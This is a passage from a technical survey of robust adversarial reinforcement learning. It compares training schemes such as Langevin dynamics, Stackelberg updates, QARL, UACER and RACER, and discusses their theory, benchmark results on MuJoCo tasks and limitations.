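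*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) states that, without such regularisation, the known policy-gradient analysis for zero-sum Markov games gives a guarantee for only one of the two players. That would be enough for robustness if that player were the agent, since the designer discards the adversary. All these Markov-game results concern finite tables of states and actions.

### Langevin dynamics: adding noise to the updates

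Looking ahead counters rotation, but training can also stop at a point that is not the saddle point. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*. The agent picks θ and the adversary picks ω, both between −2 and 2, and the return is θ²ω² − θω. The saddle point is (0, 0), with value 0, but both gradients are also zero wherever θω = ½, where the return is −¼. Writing u = θω turns the return into u² − u, which is lowest at u = ½, so the agent is making its worst possible reply to the adversary at these points.

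If training starts at (1, 1) and takes very small steps, θ² + ω² stays at 2, so the pair moves along a circle until it stops near (1.37, 0.37). Any small move by the agent from there would raise its return and make its gradient nonzero again, but the adversary's gradient is larger and pushes the pair back. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small steps, gradient ascent-descent and extragradient both stop on the curve θω = ½ from any start with θω above ½.

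Their remedy adds random noise to every update of the network weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega_t)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\,\xi,\qquad \omega\leftarrow\omega-\eta\nabla_\omega J(\theta_t,\omega)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\,\xi'$$

Here ξ and ξ′ are independent standard Gaussian draws and σ sets the noise level. Against a fixed adversary, an agent that follows this rule for long enough visits weights θ with probability proportional to e^(J/σ²), so it spends most of its time among good policies without settling on one. Each player takes several of these steps against the other's last weights, θ_t or ω_t. The algorithm then moves each player part of the way towards a running average of the weights it visited.

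The underlying aim is a mixed equilibrium, with a probability distribution over networks for each player. The expected return is linear in each distribution, which restores the structure that the minimax theorem needs. In practice, the algorithm keeps only the averages and outputs a single network per player. Kamalaruban and colleagues accordingly defend the method as a more stable way to train and do not argue that a mixed equilibrium is a better goal. (A later section covers populations of adversaries, which approximate a mixture more directly.)

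The proof that noise helps is narrow. Starting exactly on the curve, with σ = 1, two updates lower the expected value of θω by

$$4\eta^2\big(\eta(\theta^2+\omega^2)+14\eta^2\big)$$

From (1.37, 0.37) with η = 0.1, this comes to about 0.014. At σ = 0.01, the level in the paper's simulation of the example, it comes to less than a millionth. The simulated pair did escape, after more updates than the theorem covers, but there is no proof that the method reaches the saddle point. A lower θω does not imply a shorter distance to (0, 0), since θω is also zero at (2, 0).

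In the main experiments, the adversary controlled a tenth of the agent's action on eight MuJoCo tasks, including Walker, Ant and Humanoid. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained five seeds per method, then tested the agents without the adversary on robots with altered mass or friction. Agents trained with Langevin dynamics were generally more robust than those trained with ordinary gradient steps or a version of extragradient. They also did well on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' method had failed. But the comparison somewhat favours Langevin dynamics, because the search for noise settings covered 24 combinations for it and six for each of the other two methods.

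The noise also helped without an adversary. When Kamalaruban and colleagues removed the adversary and took one noisy step per update, the agent was about as robust as, or more robust than, agents trained against an adversary with the other update rules. So much of the improvement may come from the noisy search for weights rather than from better play in the game. This version takes no more computation than ordinary training. The full method takes up to 15 inner steps per update, each with its own gradients and critic update, but needs no extra simulation.

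Later tests by other groups are less favourable. Reddi and colleagues used both methods with SAC on 15 tasks and compared the resulting agents with agents trained by SAC alone. Under changed physical conditions, Langevin training improved the return by 20.0 per cent and the 2017 method improved it by 10.1 per cent. Against fresh attackers, however, the Langevin agents earned 16.6 per cent less than the SAC agents, and the 2017 method's agents earned 5.7 per cent less. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* reports the following returns against fresh attackers, as means and standard deviations over five seeds.

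| Task | 2017 method | Langevin dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 233 ± 42 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 135 ± 215 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 227 ± 54 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 ± 1 | 238 ± 180 |

Only the difference on Cartpole-Balance is large compared with the spread between seeds. Both sets of tests used strong forces and SAC, which already rewards random actions, so they differ from the original experiments in more than one way. Still, the agents that better tolerated a changed mass did not resist an attacker better.

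### The agent as leader

A designer trains the agent, fixes its policy and only then exposes it to the world. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, argue that training should reflect this order. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower replies, so the leader chooses with the reply in mind. If the adversary's best response to the agent's weights θ is r(θ), the leader's gradient has an additional term:

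$$\frac{d f(\theta,r(\theta))}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{dr}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi},\qquad \frac{dr}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\theta\,\partial\psi}\Big(-\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\psi^2}\Big)^{-1}$$

ψ stands for the adversary's weights, f for the agent's expected return, and g for the adversary's objective. Ordinary training uses only ∂f/∂θ, which treats the adversary as fixed. The second term estimates how the adversary will change its weights in response and how that change will affect the agent's return.

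In a zero-sum game, ∂f/∂ψ is zero when the adversary is at an unconstrained best response, so the extra term vanishes and the double loop can omit it. The term matters when the adversary lags behind its best response, as it does in alternating training.

In the game with return xy, the second derivative of g is zero and has no inverse. Huang and colleagues fix this by adding a constant λ to the quantity they invert. The agent's gradient then becomes y − x/λ, which pulls x towards zero. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, 100 simultaneous steps reduce the distance to the saddle point to about 0.01 of its starting value, compared with 0.61 for extragradient. A very large λ makes this pull negligible, so the updates are almost the same as plain gradient steps.

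A leader also has a well-defined goal when no saddle point exists, as in the earlier one-step game with deterministic policies. However, the leader's best deterministic policy in that game still guarantees less reward than the coin toss.

Huang and colleagues also change the adversary's objective, to discourage it from creating situations that no policy could handle. Their adversary maximises

$$g=\alpha\,(-f(\theta,\psi))+(1-\alpha)\,V^*(\psi)$$

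V\*(ψ) is the highest return that any agent could earn against this adversary. A third learner, the oracle, estimates it. Suppose one disturbance blocks the road, and the agent and the oracle both earn −10. Under another, the agent earns 0 but a better driver could earn 10. With α = 1, the blocked road scores higher on the adversary's objective, by 10 to 0. With α = 0.5, the solvable problem scores higher, by 5 to 0. The objective is then half the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the actual one.

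For α below 1, the game is general-sum, so one player's gain is not exactly the other's loss. The saddle-point guarantee of a minimum return no longer applies, and a disturbance that the adversary avoided in training may still do the agent great harm. Huang and colleagues show that a leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game if the adversary always has a single best response. They take their convergence guarantee from earlier work on Stackelberg learning. It is only local and requires regularity conditions that they do not verify for neural networks.

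One test of the method used a simulated car that had to merge onto a highway while an adversary set how aggressively another car accelerated. When a zero-sum adversary made three updates for each update of the agent, it learned to block the lane within about 20 iterations, and the agent's reward stayed at the lowest possible level for the rest of training. With α = 0.5 and the leader's gradient, the agent learned to enter the main road and move straight on to the far lane. It earned much more than the other agents across a range of aggressiveness levels. This comparison changes both the objective and the update rule, so we can't tell from it which one helped.

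A second experiment separates their effects in LunarLander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land while the adversary delays its engine commands by up to ten steps. With α fixed at 0.5 for all methods, training with the leader's gradient was steadier and varied less between seeds than training with one-to-one alternation or three adversary updates per agent update. In tests with constant delays, the full method did best for delays of up to three steps. Agents trained with α set to 0.4 or 0.5 were robust, those trained with 0 were not, and those trained with 0.6 or 1 were too cautious. A rule that adjusted α automatically did about as well as the best fixed values. Both experiments used five seeds.

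The computation is heavy. The matrix of second derivatives has n² entries for an adversary with n weights. For a network the size of the one Pinto and colleagues used on HalfCheetah, with about 5,700 weights, the matrix would have more than 32 million entries, and the program has to estimate them from noisy episodes. Huang and colleagues mention approximations that reduce this computation but leave them to future work. The oracle adds a third learner, which trains in every iteration until it stops improving.

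## Controlling the adversary's strength during training

None of these update rules determines how strong the adversary should be. The agent learns nothing if the adversary always makes the robot fall, and if the adversary is very weak, the agent trains in conditions almost the same as those in the ordinary simulator.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) demonstrated both problems with an adversary that shares the agent's motors. The simulator receives the mixture (1 − ε)a + εw, where a is the agent's action and w the adversary's. Training with ε = 0.2 sharply reduced the return on Hopper and HalfCheetah in the training environment, but ε = 0.01 did not. When Liu and colleagues changed the robots' masses, though, the agents trained with 0.2 kept more of their return on most tasks than those trained with 0.01.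 Between these values, the return in the training environment tended to fall as ε rose, but not steadily, so finding a good setting takes many training runs.

### Fixed limits and schedules

The original 2017 method uses a fixed force limit. Zhai and colleagues varied this limit from 1.3 to 5.8 on four tasks. On the inverted pendulum and its two-link version, the method learned a stable controller up to a certain limit, but quickly lost the ability to do so above it. On HalfCheetah, which is hard to knock over, the limit made no significant difference. Results on Hopper were erratic. Zhai and colleagues' explanation is that a forward push disrupts hopping more than a backward one, so a higher limit does not always produce a more harmful adversary.

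A designer therefore has to choose a limit for each robot. Reddi and colleagues used limits ranging from 0.0005 for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, to 10 for a running four-legged robot. Song and Schneider observe in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum* (2022) that such adversaries often need expert supervision so that they don't become too hard for the agent.

Limiting the adversary early in training lets the agent learn the basic task first. The simplest schedule delays the adversary's start. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that their simulated car earned no reward if the adversary interfered from the beginning, so they trained the agent alone for 550,000 steps. Curriculum Adversarial Training, a 2022 method by Sheng and colleagues, increases the adversary's force gradually. In the version that Reddi and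 colleagues tested, the limit on the force is zero for the first 40 of 200 iterations, then rises linearly to full strength at iteration 160. This schedule is fixed in advance, so the limit doesn't adjust to how quickly the agent learns.

Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, strengthen the adversary according to how well the agents perform. Their adversary alters the screen image that a game-playing agent sees, and its budget is the largest change it may make to a pixel. At each stage they train several agents and pass the best one to the next stage. If that agent already withstands larger changes, they skip to a later stage. On Pong, their agents tolerated changes of up to 25 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

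### An adaptive coefficient

Liu and colleagues' method, A2P, adjusts the mixing coefficient ε continually during training. The program measures the distance d between the agent's action and the adversary's, compares it with a running average d̄ of earlier distances, and sets

$$\varepsilon\;\leftarrow\;\varepsilon+c\cdot\mathrm{sgn}(\bar d-d)\,\sigma(|\bar d-d|)$$

The constant c is small, sgn gives the sign, and σ controls the step size. The formula gives the adversary more influence when its action is closer than usual to the agent's, but Liu and colleagues write that the attack should weaken when the two actions are close. The formula makes more sense than their explanation, because the adversary displaces the agent's action by ε times d, and raising ε when d is small keeps the displacement fairly steady.

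During training on four MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds each, A2P agents earned about as much reward as plain SAC agents on most tasks, while agents trained with a fixed coefficient earned less. Liu and colleagues then removed the adversary and tested every agent on 121 combinations of mass and friction per task. A2P was the most robust method on all four tasks, and it also did better than drawing ε at random.

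One of the paper's checks weakens the case for training against an adversary. A momentum factor sets how slowly d̄ changes. At a factor of 1, d̄ stays at its starting value of zero, so the formula lowers ε until the adversary has no influence. On Hopper, agents trained with this setting earned 2,972 ± 537 without an attack and 2,566 ± 791 when an attacker altered their observations. Agents trained with the best setting earned 3,043 ± 477 and 2,621 ± 806, respectively. If the code follows the printed formula, training against the adversary made almost no difference in this check, although it did not vary mass or friction.

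### A stability constraint

Zhai and colleagues limit the effect of a push instead of its size. They borrow the dissipation inequality from H-infinity control:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')]-F(s)\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(\lambda^{2}\lVert w\rVert-\lVert r\rVert\big)$$

F is a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to measure stored energy that should not build up. The constant λ sets how much effect each unit of disturbance w may have. Both players' objectives include a penalty that grows as the left side rises relative to the right. The penalty discourages the adversary from applying pushes that destabilise the robot out of proportion to their size, and gives the agent an extra incentive to restore stability.

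The supporting theorem does not apply to the trained system. It requires F to lie between two positive multiples of the reward, but Zhai and colleagues fit F to the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected and is often negative. The reward in the inequality is also an error signal to keep small, whereas the agent tries to maximize its reward.

The experiments are more persuasive. Zhai and colleagues tested 100 combinations of masses for two body parts, scaling each mass to between 0.1 and 1.9 times its normal value. The table shows how many combinations each method handled with a failure rate below 2 per cent, averaged over seven seeds.

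| Training | Inverted pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| Random masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| 2017 method | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Stability constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

The constrained method beat training with random masses on three of the four tasks, even though the random-mass agents trained on the same range of masses used in the test. It also kept working on both pendulums at forces that made the 2017 method fail. All methods used the same number of simulated steps, so extra simulation cannot explain the 2017 method's advantage over PPO here.

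Zhai and colleagues then took a controller trained in simulation and used it to fly a real quadcopter through racing gates with loads of up to 99 g. Its average error was lower than a conventional controller's in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32), but slightly higher in yaw (0.07 against 0.05). They did not fly a controller trained with the 2017 method, so the flights do not isolate the benefit of the constraint.

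### Risk as disagreement between critics

Once their delayed adversary starts, Pan and colleagues make it seek danger while the agent avoids it. Each player has ten value estimators, which share most of a network but learn from different samples of its experience. The variance of their estimates serves as the measure of risk:

$$\hat Q_{\text{agent}}=Q_{\text{agent}}-0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_{\text{agent}}),\qquad \hat Q_{\text{adv}}=Q_{\text{adv}}+0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_{\text{adv}})$$

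The agent drives a simulated racing car, and the adversary takes over the controls for one step in every eleven. The agent receives small positive rewards for driving well and a penalty of 2.5 for crashing or getting stuck. The table shows each method's best average crash penalty per episode, where values closer to zero are better. All agents in the table use ten estimators.

| Training | No interference | Random interference | Trained adversary |
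|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random interference | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random interference, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary, risk terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A score of −0.1 corresponds to one penalty every 25 episodes, and −2.5 to one every episode. Against a trained adversary, risk terms made little difference if the agent had trained with only random interference, but a large difference if it had trained against an adversary. Pan and colleagues report the best average reached during training, which makes every method look better than it is.

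The variance measures unfamiliarity more than danger. If all ten estimators have learned that a state leads to a crash, their estimates are similar and the variance is low. The agent avoids that state because of the crash penalty, and the risk term mainly keeps it away from unfamiliar states.

### QARL: an adversary that makes mistakes

Reddi and colleagues soften the adversary by making it less accurate. Their method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), builds on the entropy-regularised game from the previous section but gives the two players separate temperatures:

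$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\;J(\pi,\nu)+\tau_{\pi}H(\pi)-\tau_{\nu}H(\nu)$$

H is again the entropy, and the solution is again a quantal response equilibrium, in which the adversary chooses each push w with probability

$$\nu^{*}(w\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{-Q(s,w)/\tau_{\nu}}$$

Q(s, w) is the return the agent can expect after the adversary applies push w in state s. Economists call a player that chooses this way boundedly rational, and the temperature sets how rational it is. An infinite temperature gives random pushes, and a temperature of zero gives the original game.

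With continuous actions, a program can't compute these probabilities exactly, because it would have to sum over every possible push. SAC already trains policies of approximately this form, so Reddi and colleagues use it for both players. Both networks receive the adversary's temperature as an input.

The program draws temperatures from a gamma distribution whose mean falls from 0.05 to 0.001 if training goes well. Each of the 200 iterations has four steps.

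1. Draw several temperatures from p.
2. Run episodes at each temperature and update the adversary.
3. Run new episodes at the same temperatures and update the agent.
4. Move p towards its target, p\*, subject to two constraints.

The last step solves

$$\min_{p}\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^{*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}[J_{\tau}]\ge\xi,\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})\le 0.5$$

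J_τ is the agent's return against an adversary with temperature τ. The program estimates the average return under a proposed p by reweighting recent episodes instead of running new ones for each candidate. The first constraint lets the temperature fall only if the agent's expected return stays above the threshold ξ. If the return drops below ξ, the temperature stays the same or rises. The second constraint prevents sudden changes in temperature. Reddi and colleagues found that a tighter limit on these changes left the adversary too random at the end of training, while a looser one changed its behaviour faster than the agent could adapt.

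The designer still has to choose the threshold ξ and the maximum force for each task. Reddi and colleagues set ξ to 5 on Hopper-Hop and 10 on the Walker tasks. When another group later tested QARL agents against new adversaries, the agents earned about 9 on Hopper-Hop and 254 on Walker-Run. The threshold is so low on Walker-Run that it only guards against a collapse in performance, but it is demanding on Hopper-Hop.

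The starting adversary is also less random than expected from the theory. At a temperature of 0.05, a push that lowers the agent's return by 0.2 more than another push does is 55 times as likely in equilibrium. Early on, the adversary's lack of training may protect the agent as much as the temperature does.

### The comparison on 15 tasks

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with other methods on 15 tasks, mostly from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of MuJoCo environments. They trained ten seeds per method and deliberately chose strong forces. They also built a "force curriculum", which applies the same automatic rule to the adversary's maximum force, to separate the effect of temperature from the effect of gradual training. The percentages are relative to SAC trained without an adversary.

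| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin dynamics | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Curriculum Adversarial Training | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Robustness is the return without an adversary when conditions such as mass and friction change. "Performance" is less clearly defined. In the main plots, Reddi and colleagues use it for the return against a fresh attacker, but in the text they say the other methods lose "nominal performance". They also write that every method was more robust than SAC, but the force curriculum was not.

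The force curriculum is the most informative comparison because it differs from QARL mainly in which aspect of the adversary it weakens. It starts the agent with only tiny pushes. QARL's high-temperature adversary can push at full strength from the start but aims badly, so the agent meets large disturbances from many directions while still being able to learn. This early exposure may explain QARL's advantage, since random forces alone helped in some of the earlier experiments. The comparisons with Langevin dynamics and Curriculum Adversarial Training are less direct because their adversaries acted through the agent's own motors.

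In a separate maze task, a four-legged robot had to cross a zone where the adversary blew wind at it. Training with the 2017 method converged to a poor policy. The QARL agent learned to anchor itself with one leg while using the others to move towards the goal, and it withstood winds four times as strong as those in training.

If the first column does measure nominal performance, it conflicts with the 2017 results, where Pinto and colleagues' adversarially trained agents matched or beat the ordinary ones on most tasks. But Pinto and colleagues compared the best of 50 policies, which hides failed runs, whereas Reddi and colleagues averaged over all seeds. The later experiments also used stronger disturbances and replaced TRPO with SAC, which already explores widely and so has less to gain from an adversary that drives it into unfamiliar states. A designer should therefore not expect adversarial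 training to improve nominal performance, although it can in some settings.

### UACER: five critics instead of two

SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower of their value estimates, because critics tend to overestimate. When the adversary's behaviour keeps changing, the two estimates differ more, and the lower one becomes too low. The agent may then reject a good action because one critic has undervalued it.

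Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, replace the minimum with an average of five critics plus a bonus for disagreement:

$$Q=\mu+\beta_n\,\sigma,\qquad \beta_n=0.85\,e^{-3n/N}+0.15$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates, n is the current iteration and N the total. The weight β_n falls from 1 to about 0.19 during training. If the critics estimate 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the combined value is about 108 at the start and 101.5 at the end. The bonus makes the agent try uncertain actions early on. Each critic has its own random starting weights, and the activation functions in their layers vary, to keep the critics different.

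Wu and colleagues added this to QARL and tested it on four tasks with five seeds. In ablations, replacing the new formula with SAC's minimum hurt performance the most. Going back to two critics was the next most harmful change on most tasks. Three pessimistic ways of combining the critics also did worse. Using more than five critics helped little further and sometimes reduced robustness.

Wu and colleagues write that UACER inherits convergence to a Nash equilibrium from the methods it extends. However, the 2017 loop has no such guarantee. Their own theorem covers only the value estimates, and it assumes that each critic is right on average, which adversarial training makes doubtful.

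### RACER: an adversary that avoids wrecking the agent

The same group's next method, RACER, changes the adversary's goal. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, the agent still earns its ordinary reward r, but the adversary earns

$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\big(r+R(s)\big)$$

R(s) is zero in safe states and grows as the robot approaches failure. The two rewards now sum to −R(s), so the game is no longer zero-sum. The adversary is rewarded for reducing the agent's reward but penalised when the robot is about to fall. In a test on Walker-Run, weakening the adversary in risky states produced higher and steadier returns than ignoring risk, while strengthening it in those states destabilised training.

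The designer has to define danger for each robot. For the walker, R rises when the torso drops below 1.2, when it tilts, and when the robot moves faster than 2. But Walker-Run rewards speeds up to 8 m/s, so slowing the robot lowers both the agent's reward and the adversary's penalty. The speed term in R therefore strengthens the adversary's incentive to interfere with running instead of weakening it.

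RACER also addresses critic disagreement, but in the opposite way to UACER. It keeps two critics and SAC's minimum, and adds a penalty when their estimates q₀ and q₁ differ:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4S}\right]$$

S is the average size of the estimates, and the recommended λ is 10⁻⁴. This penalty is very weak. If the critics estimate 90 and 100, its gradient is about 0.000005, while a prediction error of 0.1 produces a gradient of 0.2 in the ordinary critic loss.

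The reported effect of λ is also irregular. On all four tasks, robustness was lower with λ = 10⁻³ than with no penalty, but higher with 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴. With five seeds and results that varied widely, this pattern could be due to chance. In the other ablation, the risk term appeared to speed up early learning and the penalty to steady later training, and the two appeared to work best together.

The table below combines the two sets of results against fresh attackers. The figures are mean returns out of a possible 500, with standard deviations over five seeds. A dash means the group did not test the method on that task.

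| Task | 2017 method | QARL | UACER | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 | 300 ± 47 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 | 310 ± 27 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | – | 190 ± 191 |
| Hopper-Hop | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | – |
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 | – |

QARL and the 2017 method score similarly on every task, even though the group used QARL's public code. These tests do not reproduce a clear advantage for QARL against attackers, but they do not contradict its larger advantage under changed physics. UACER's lead is large on three of its four tasks. RACER's lead over QARL is smaller than the spread between seeds on every task in the table, and both methods score about 498 on Cartpole-Balance. The group did not compare RACER with UACER directly, but UACER scored higher on the two tasks that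 both experiments included.

### How much of the worst-case guarantee survives

A schedule that ends at full strength changes only the route to the saddle point, not the saddle point itself. QARL approximately preserves the worst case if the temperature gets low enough. Suppose the adversary chooses among d possible pushes and plays the best response for its temperature τ. The agent's return against it then exceeds the true worst case by at most

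$$\frac{\tau\log d}{1-\gamma}$$

With 1,000 possible pushes and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.7 at the target temperature of 0.001 but 35 at the starting temperature of 0.05, on tasks where the discounted return cannot exceed 100. QARL stops lowering the temperature when the agent performs poorly, so the bound may stay loose on the hardest tasks. A2P has a related weakness because it sets ε itself, so the designer cannot know in advance how strong an adversary the agent will train against.

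RACER loses the guarantee even when its adversary is at full strength. Suppose an adversary can either slow a robot, reducing its return to 60, or knock it over, reducing its return to zero. If the fall carries a risk penalty of more than 60, RACER's adversary will only slow the robot. The agent then earns 60 in training, although an attacker with the same force could reduce its return to zero. Huang and colleagues' regret-based adversary has the same limitation. UACER changes how the players estimate their rewards but not the rewards themselves, so the underlying game's saddle point stays the same.

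A fresh attacker with the original reward can find the attacks that a softened adversary avoided. The table gives the returns of RACER's agents against such attackers. These returns are better evidence of the worst-case return than those from training, but they are still only upper estimates of it.

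## Adversaries that change the agent's actions

Pinto and colleagues rejected an adversary that shares the agent's controls because they considered it too narrow. Tessler and colleagues chose this kind of adversary because it leaves the designer with far fewer choices. The designer sets the adversary's influence with a single number α, between 0 and 1, instead of deciding where on the robot a force acts and how large it may be at each point.

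### Two ways to interfere

In the probabilistic version, the environment executes the agent's action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action with probability α. The executed action therefore follows the distribution

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)+\alpha\,\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

In the noisy version, the environment blends the agent's action a and the adversary's action b at every step:

$$u=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b$$

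Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a constant force, such as extra weight. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, α is 0.1, the agent always plays 1 and the adversary always plays −1. The probabilistic version executes 1 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the rest. The noisy version executes 0.8 on every step. Both average 0.8, but only the noisy version resembles a heavier robot, with the same effect as the 25 per cent of extra mass in the earlier example.

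A2P and the Langevin experiments used the noisy version. *Neetyabhas* (2026) applies it outside robotics, in simulations of public policy, where the agent's action is a government directive and α is the share of people who act against the directive, for example by breaking a lockdown.

### One number instead of a set of models

Each adversary policy ν turns the simulator into a different environment. In the probabilistic version its transition function is

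$$P_{\nu}(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu(\cdot\mid s)}\big[P(s'\mid s,b)\big]$$

and the reward changes in the same way. The collection of these environments, one for every possible ν, is an uncertainty set. Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent's best policy in the game is also the best policy for the worst environment in this set. The designer picks α and never has to write the set down. The adversary chooses separately in each state, so the set is rectangular across states and dynamic programming still works. The noisy version implies a set too, with transition functions

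$$P_{\nu}(s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu(\cdot\mid s)}\big[P(s'\mid s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b)\big]$$

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this convenience limits what the agent is protected against. Both sets contain only changes that the robot's own actions could cause, so neither covers a gust of wind that hits a hopping robot in mid-air.

The probabilistic set also leaves out small constant errors. In a simulator without noise, every environment in the set moves the robot to the predicted next state with probability at least 1 − α. A robot with the wrong mass misses the predicted state at almost every step, so the guarantee does not apply to it, however small the error. The noisy set can include such a robot if the adversary's share of the motor command is large enough to reproduce the effect of the wrong mass.

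### Why the probabilistic version needs no randomness

Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for executing action a in state s plus the discounted value of the next state. In the probabilistic version, the value of a state splits into two parts:

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_{a}Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_{b}Q(s,b)$$

Neither player's best action depends on the other's, so neither gains by hiding its choice. A deterministic saddle point therefore always exists, and the order of play makes no difference. If the adversary replaces the agent's action a quarter of the time in the earlier one-step game with payoff u², the agent gets 0.75 on average, whichever player commits first.

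In the noisy version, both actions enter the same term, Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb), so the best a can depend on b. This is why the same game with blended actions gave a payoff of 0.25 or 0.5625, depending on the order of play, when neither player could randomise. At α = 0.5, the noisy adversary can cancel any single action and reduce the agent's payoff to zero, while the probabilistic version still guarantees the agent 0.5.

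### Policy iteration

Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm for the probabilistic version that provably finds the value of the game when there are finitely many states and the program can calculate values exactly. The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Freeze the adversary and compute the agent's best response, which is an ordinary Markov decision process.
2. Compute the value v of the resulting pair of policies. In each state, find the action that minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted v of the next state. Call this policy ν′.
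3. Move the adversary part of the way towards it: ν ← (1 − η)ν + ην′, with η between 0 and 1.

If v_k is the value after k rounds and v\* is the value of the game, then

$$\lVert v_k-v^*\rVert_\infty\;\le\;(1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\lVert v_{k-1}-v^*\rVert_\infty$$

The norm is the largest error over all states. With γ = 0.99 and full steps (η = 1), each round removes at least 1 per cent of the error, so a tenfold reduction takes at most about 230 rounds. With η = 0.1, it can take about 2,300 rounds. Tessler and colleagues expect smaller steps to be less sensitive to errors in the estimated values, but did not prove this. They point out that a small change in the adversary can greatly change the agent's best response.

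The values approach v\* from above, so a designer who stops early will overestimate what the agent can guarantee. Here the agent responds fully and the adversary takes small steps, the reverse of the double loop for linear systems. The convergence proof also holds if these roles are swapped.

The noisy version is harder because step 2 becomes a small game in every state, in which both players may have to randomise. Finishing with the agent's best response is also unsafe, as the pair a = 1 and b = 0 showed in the one-step game. In the probabilistic version, by contrast, a policy that responds best in every state to a saddle-point adversary is robust.

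### The deep version and its results in 2019

For robots, Tessler and colleagues adapted deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a deterministic policy by following the slope of a critic. The agent and the adversary each have a network, and they share one critic and one store of past experience. In the probabilistic version, the critic learns to predict

$$r+\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\mu(s'))+\alpha\,Q(s',\bar\mu(s'))\big]$$

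where μ is the agent's policy and μ̄ the adversary's. The agent changes its weights to raise Q and the adversary changes its own to lower it. After every ten agent updates, the adversary makes one. Because both learn from the same stored experience, the adversary needs no episodes of its own, unlike the adversary in the 2017 loop.

Tessler and colleagues used the same scheme for the noisy version, with one adversary update per agent update, and call it a heuristic in that case. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) warn in *RRLS*, a suite of robustness benchmarks, that the scheme can fail to reach a saddle point. Langevin dynamics was meant to address this problem.

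Tessler and colleagues tuned both versions on Hopper, with five seeds per setting, and tested the agents without an adversary on body masses not seen in training. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse outside that range. They found no clear pattern for the noisy version, and slight changes in the settings could alter its results radically. The probabilistic version also beat ordinary DDPG when they removed the usual exploration noise, which suggests that the adversary's actions were enough to make the agent explore.

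Tessler and colleagues then applied the settings they had tuned on Hopper to other MuJoCo tasks. On most of them, both versions did better than DDPG, with and without disturbances. On InvertedPendulum, however, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that the settings may not suit a pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to balance the pole at all.

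Two further experiments tested the explanation for the gains. In one, the agent trained with the robust updates but collected its experience without interference. The noisy version kept most of its improvement, while the probabilistic version lost it, so the probabilistic agent needed to experience the interference to improve.

In the other experiment, the adversary made several updates for each agent update. The theory predicts no difference for the probabilistic version, but performance fell. This does not necessarily contradict the theorem, which assumes that one player reaches its exact best response. Because the total number of steps was fixed, the agent also received fewer updates, and Tessler and colleagues could not tell whether the drop came from this or from early convergence to a poor policy.

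### A sample-efficient algorithm

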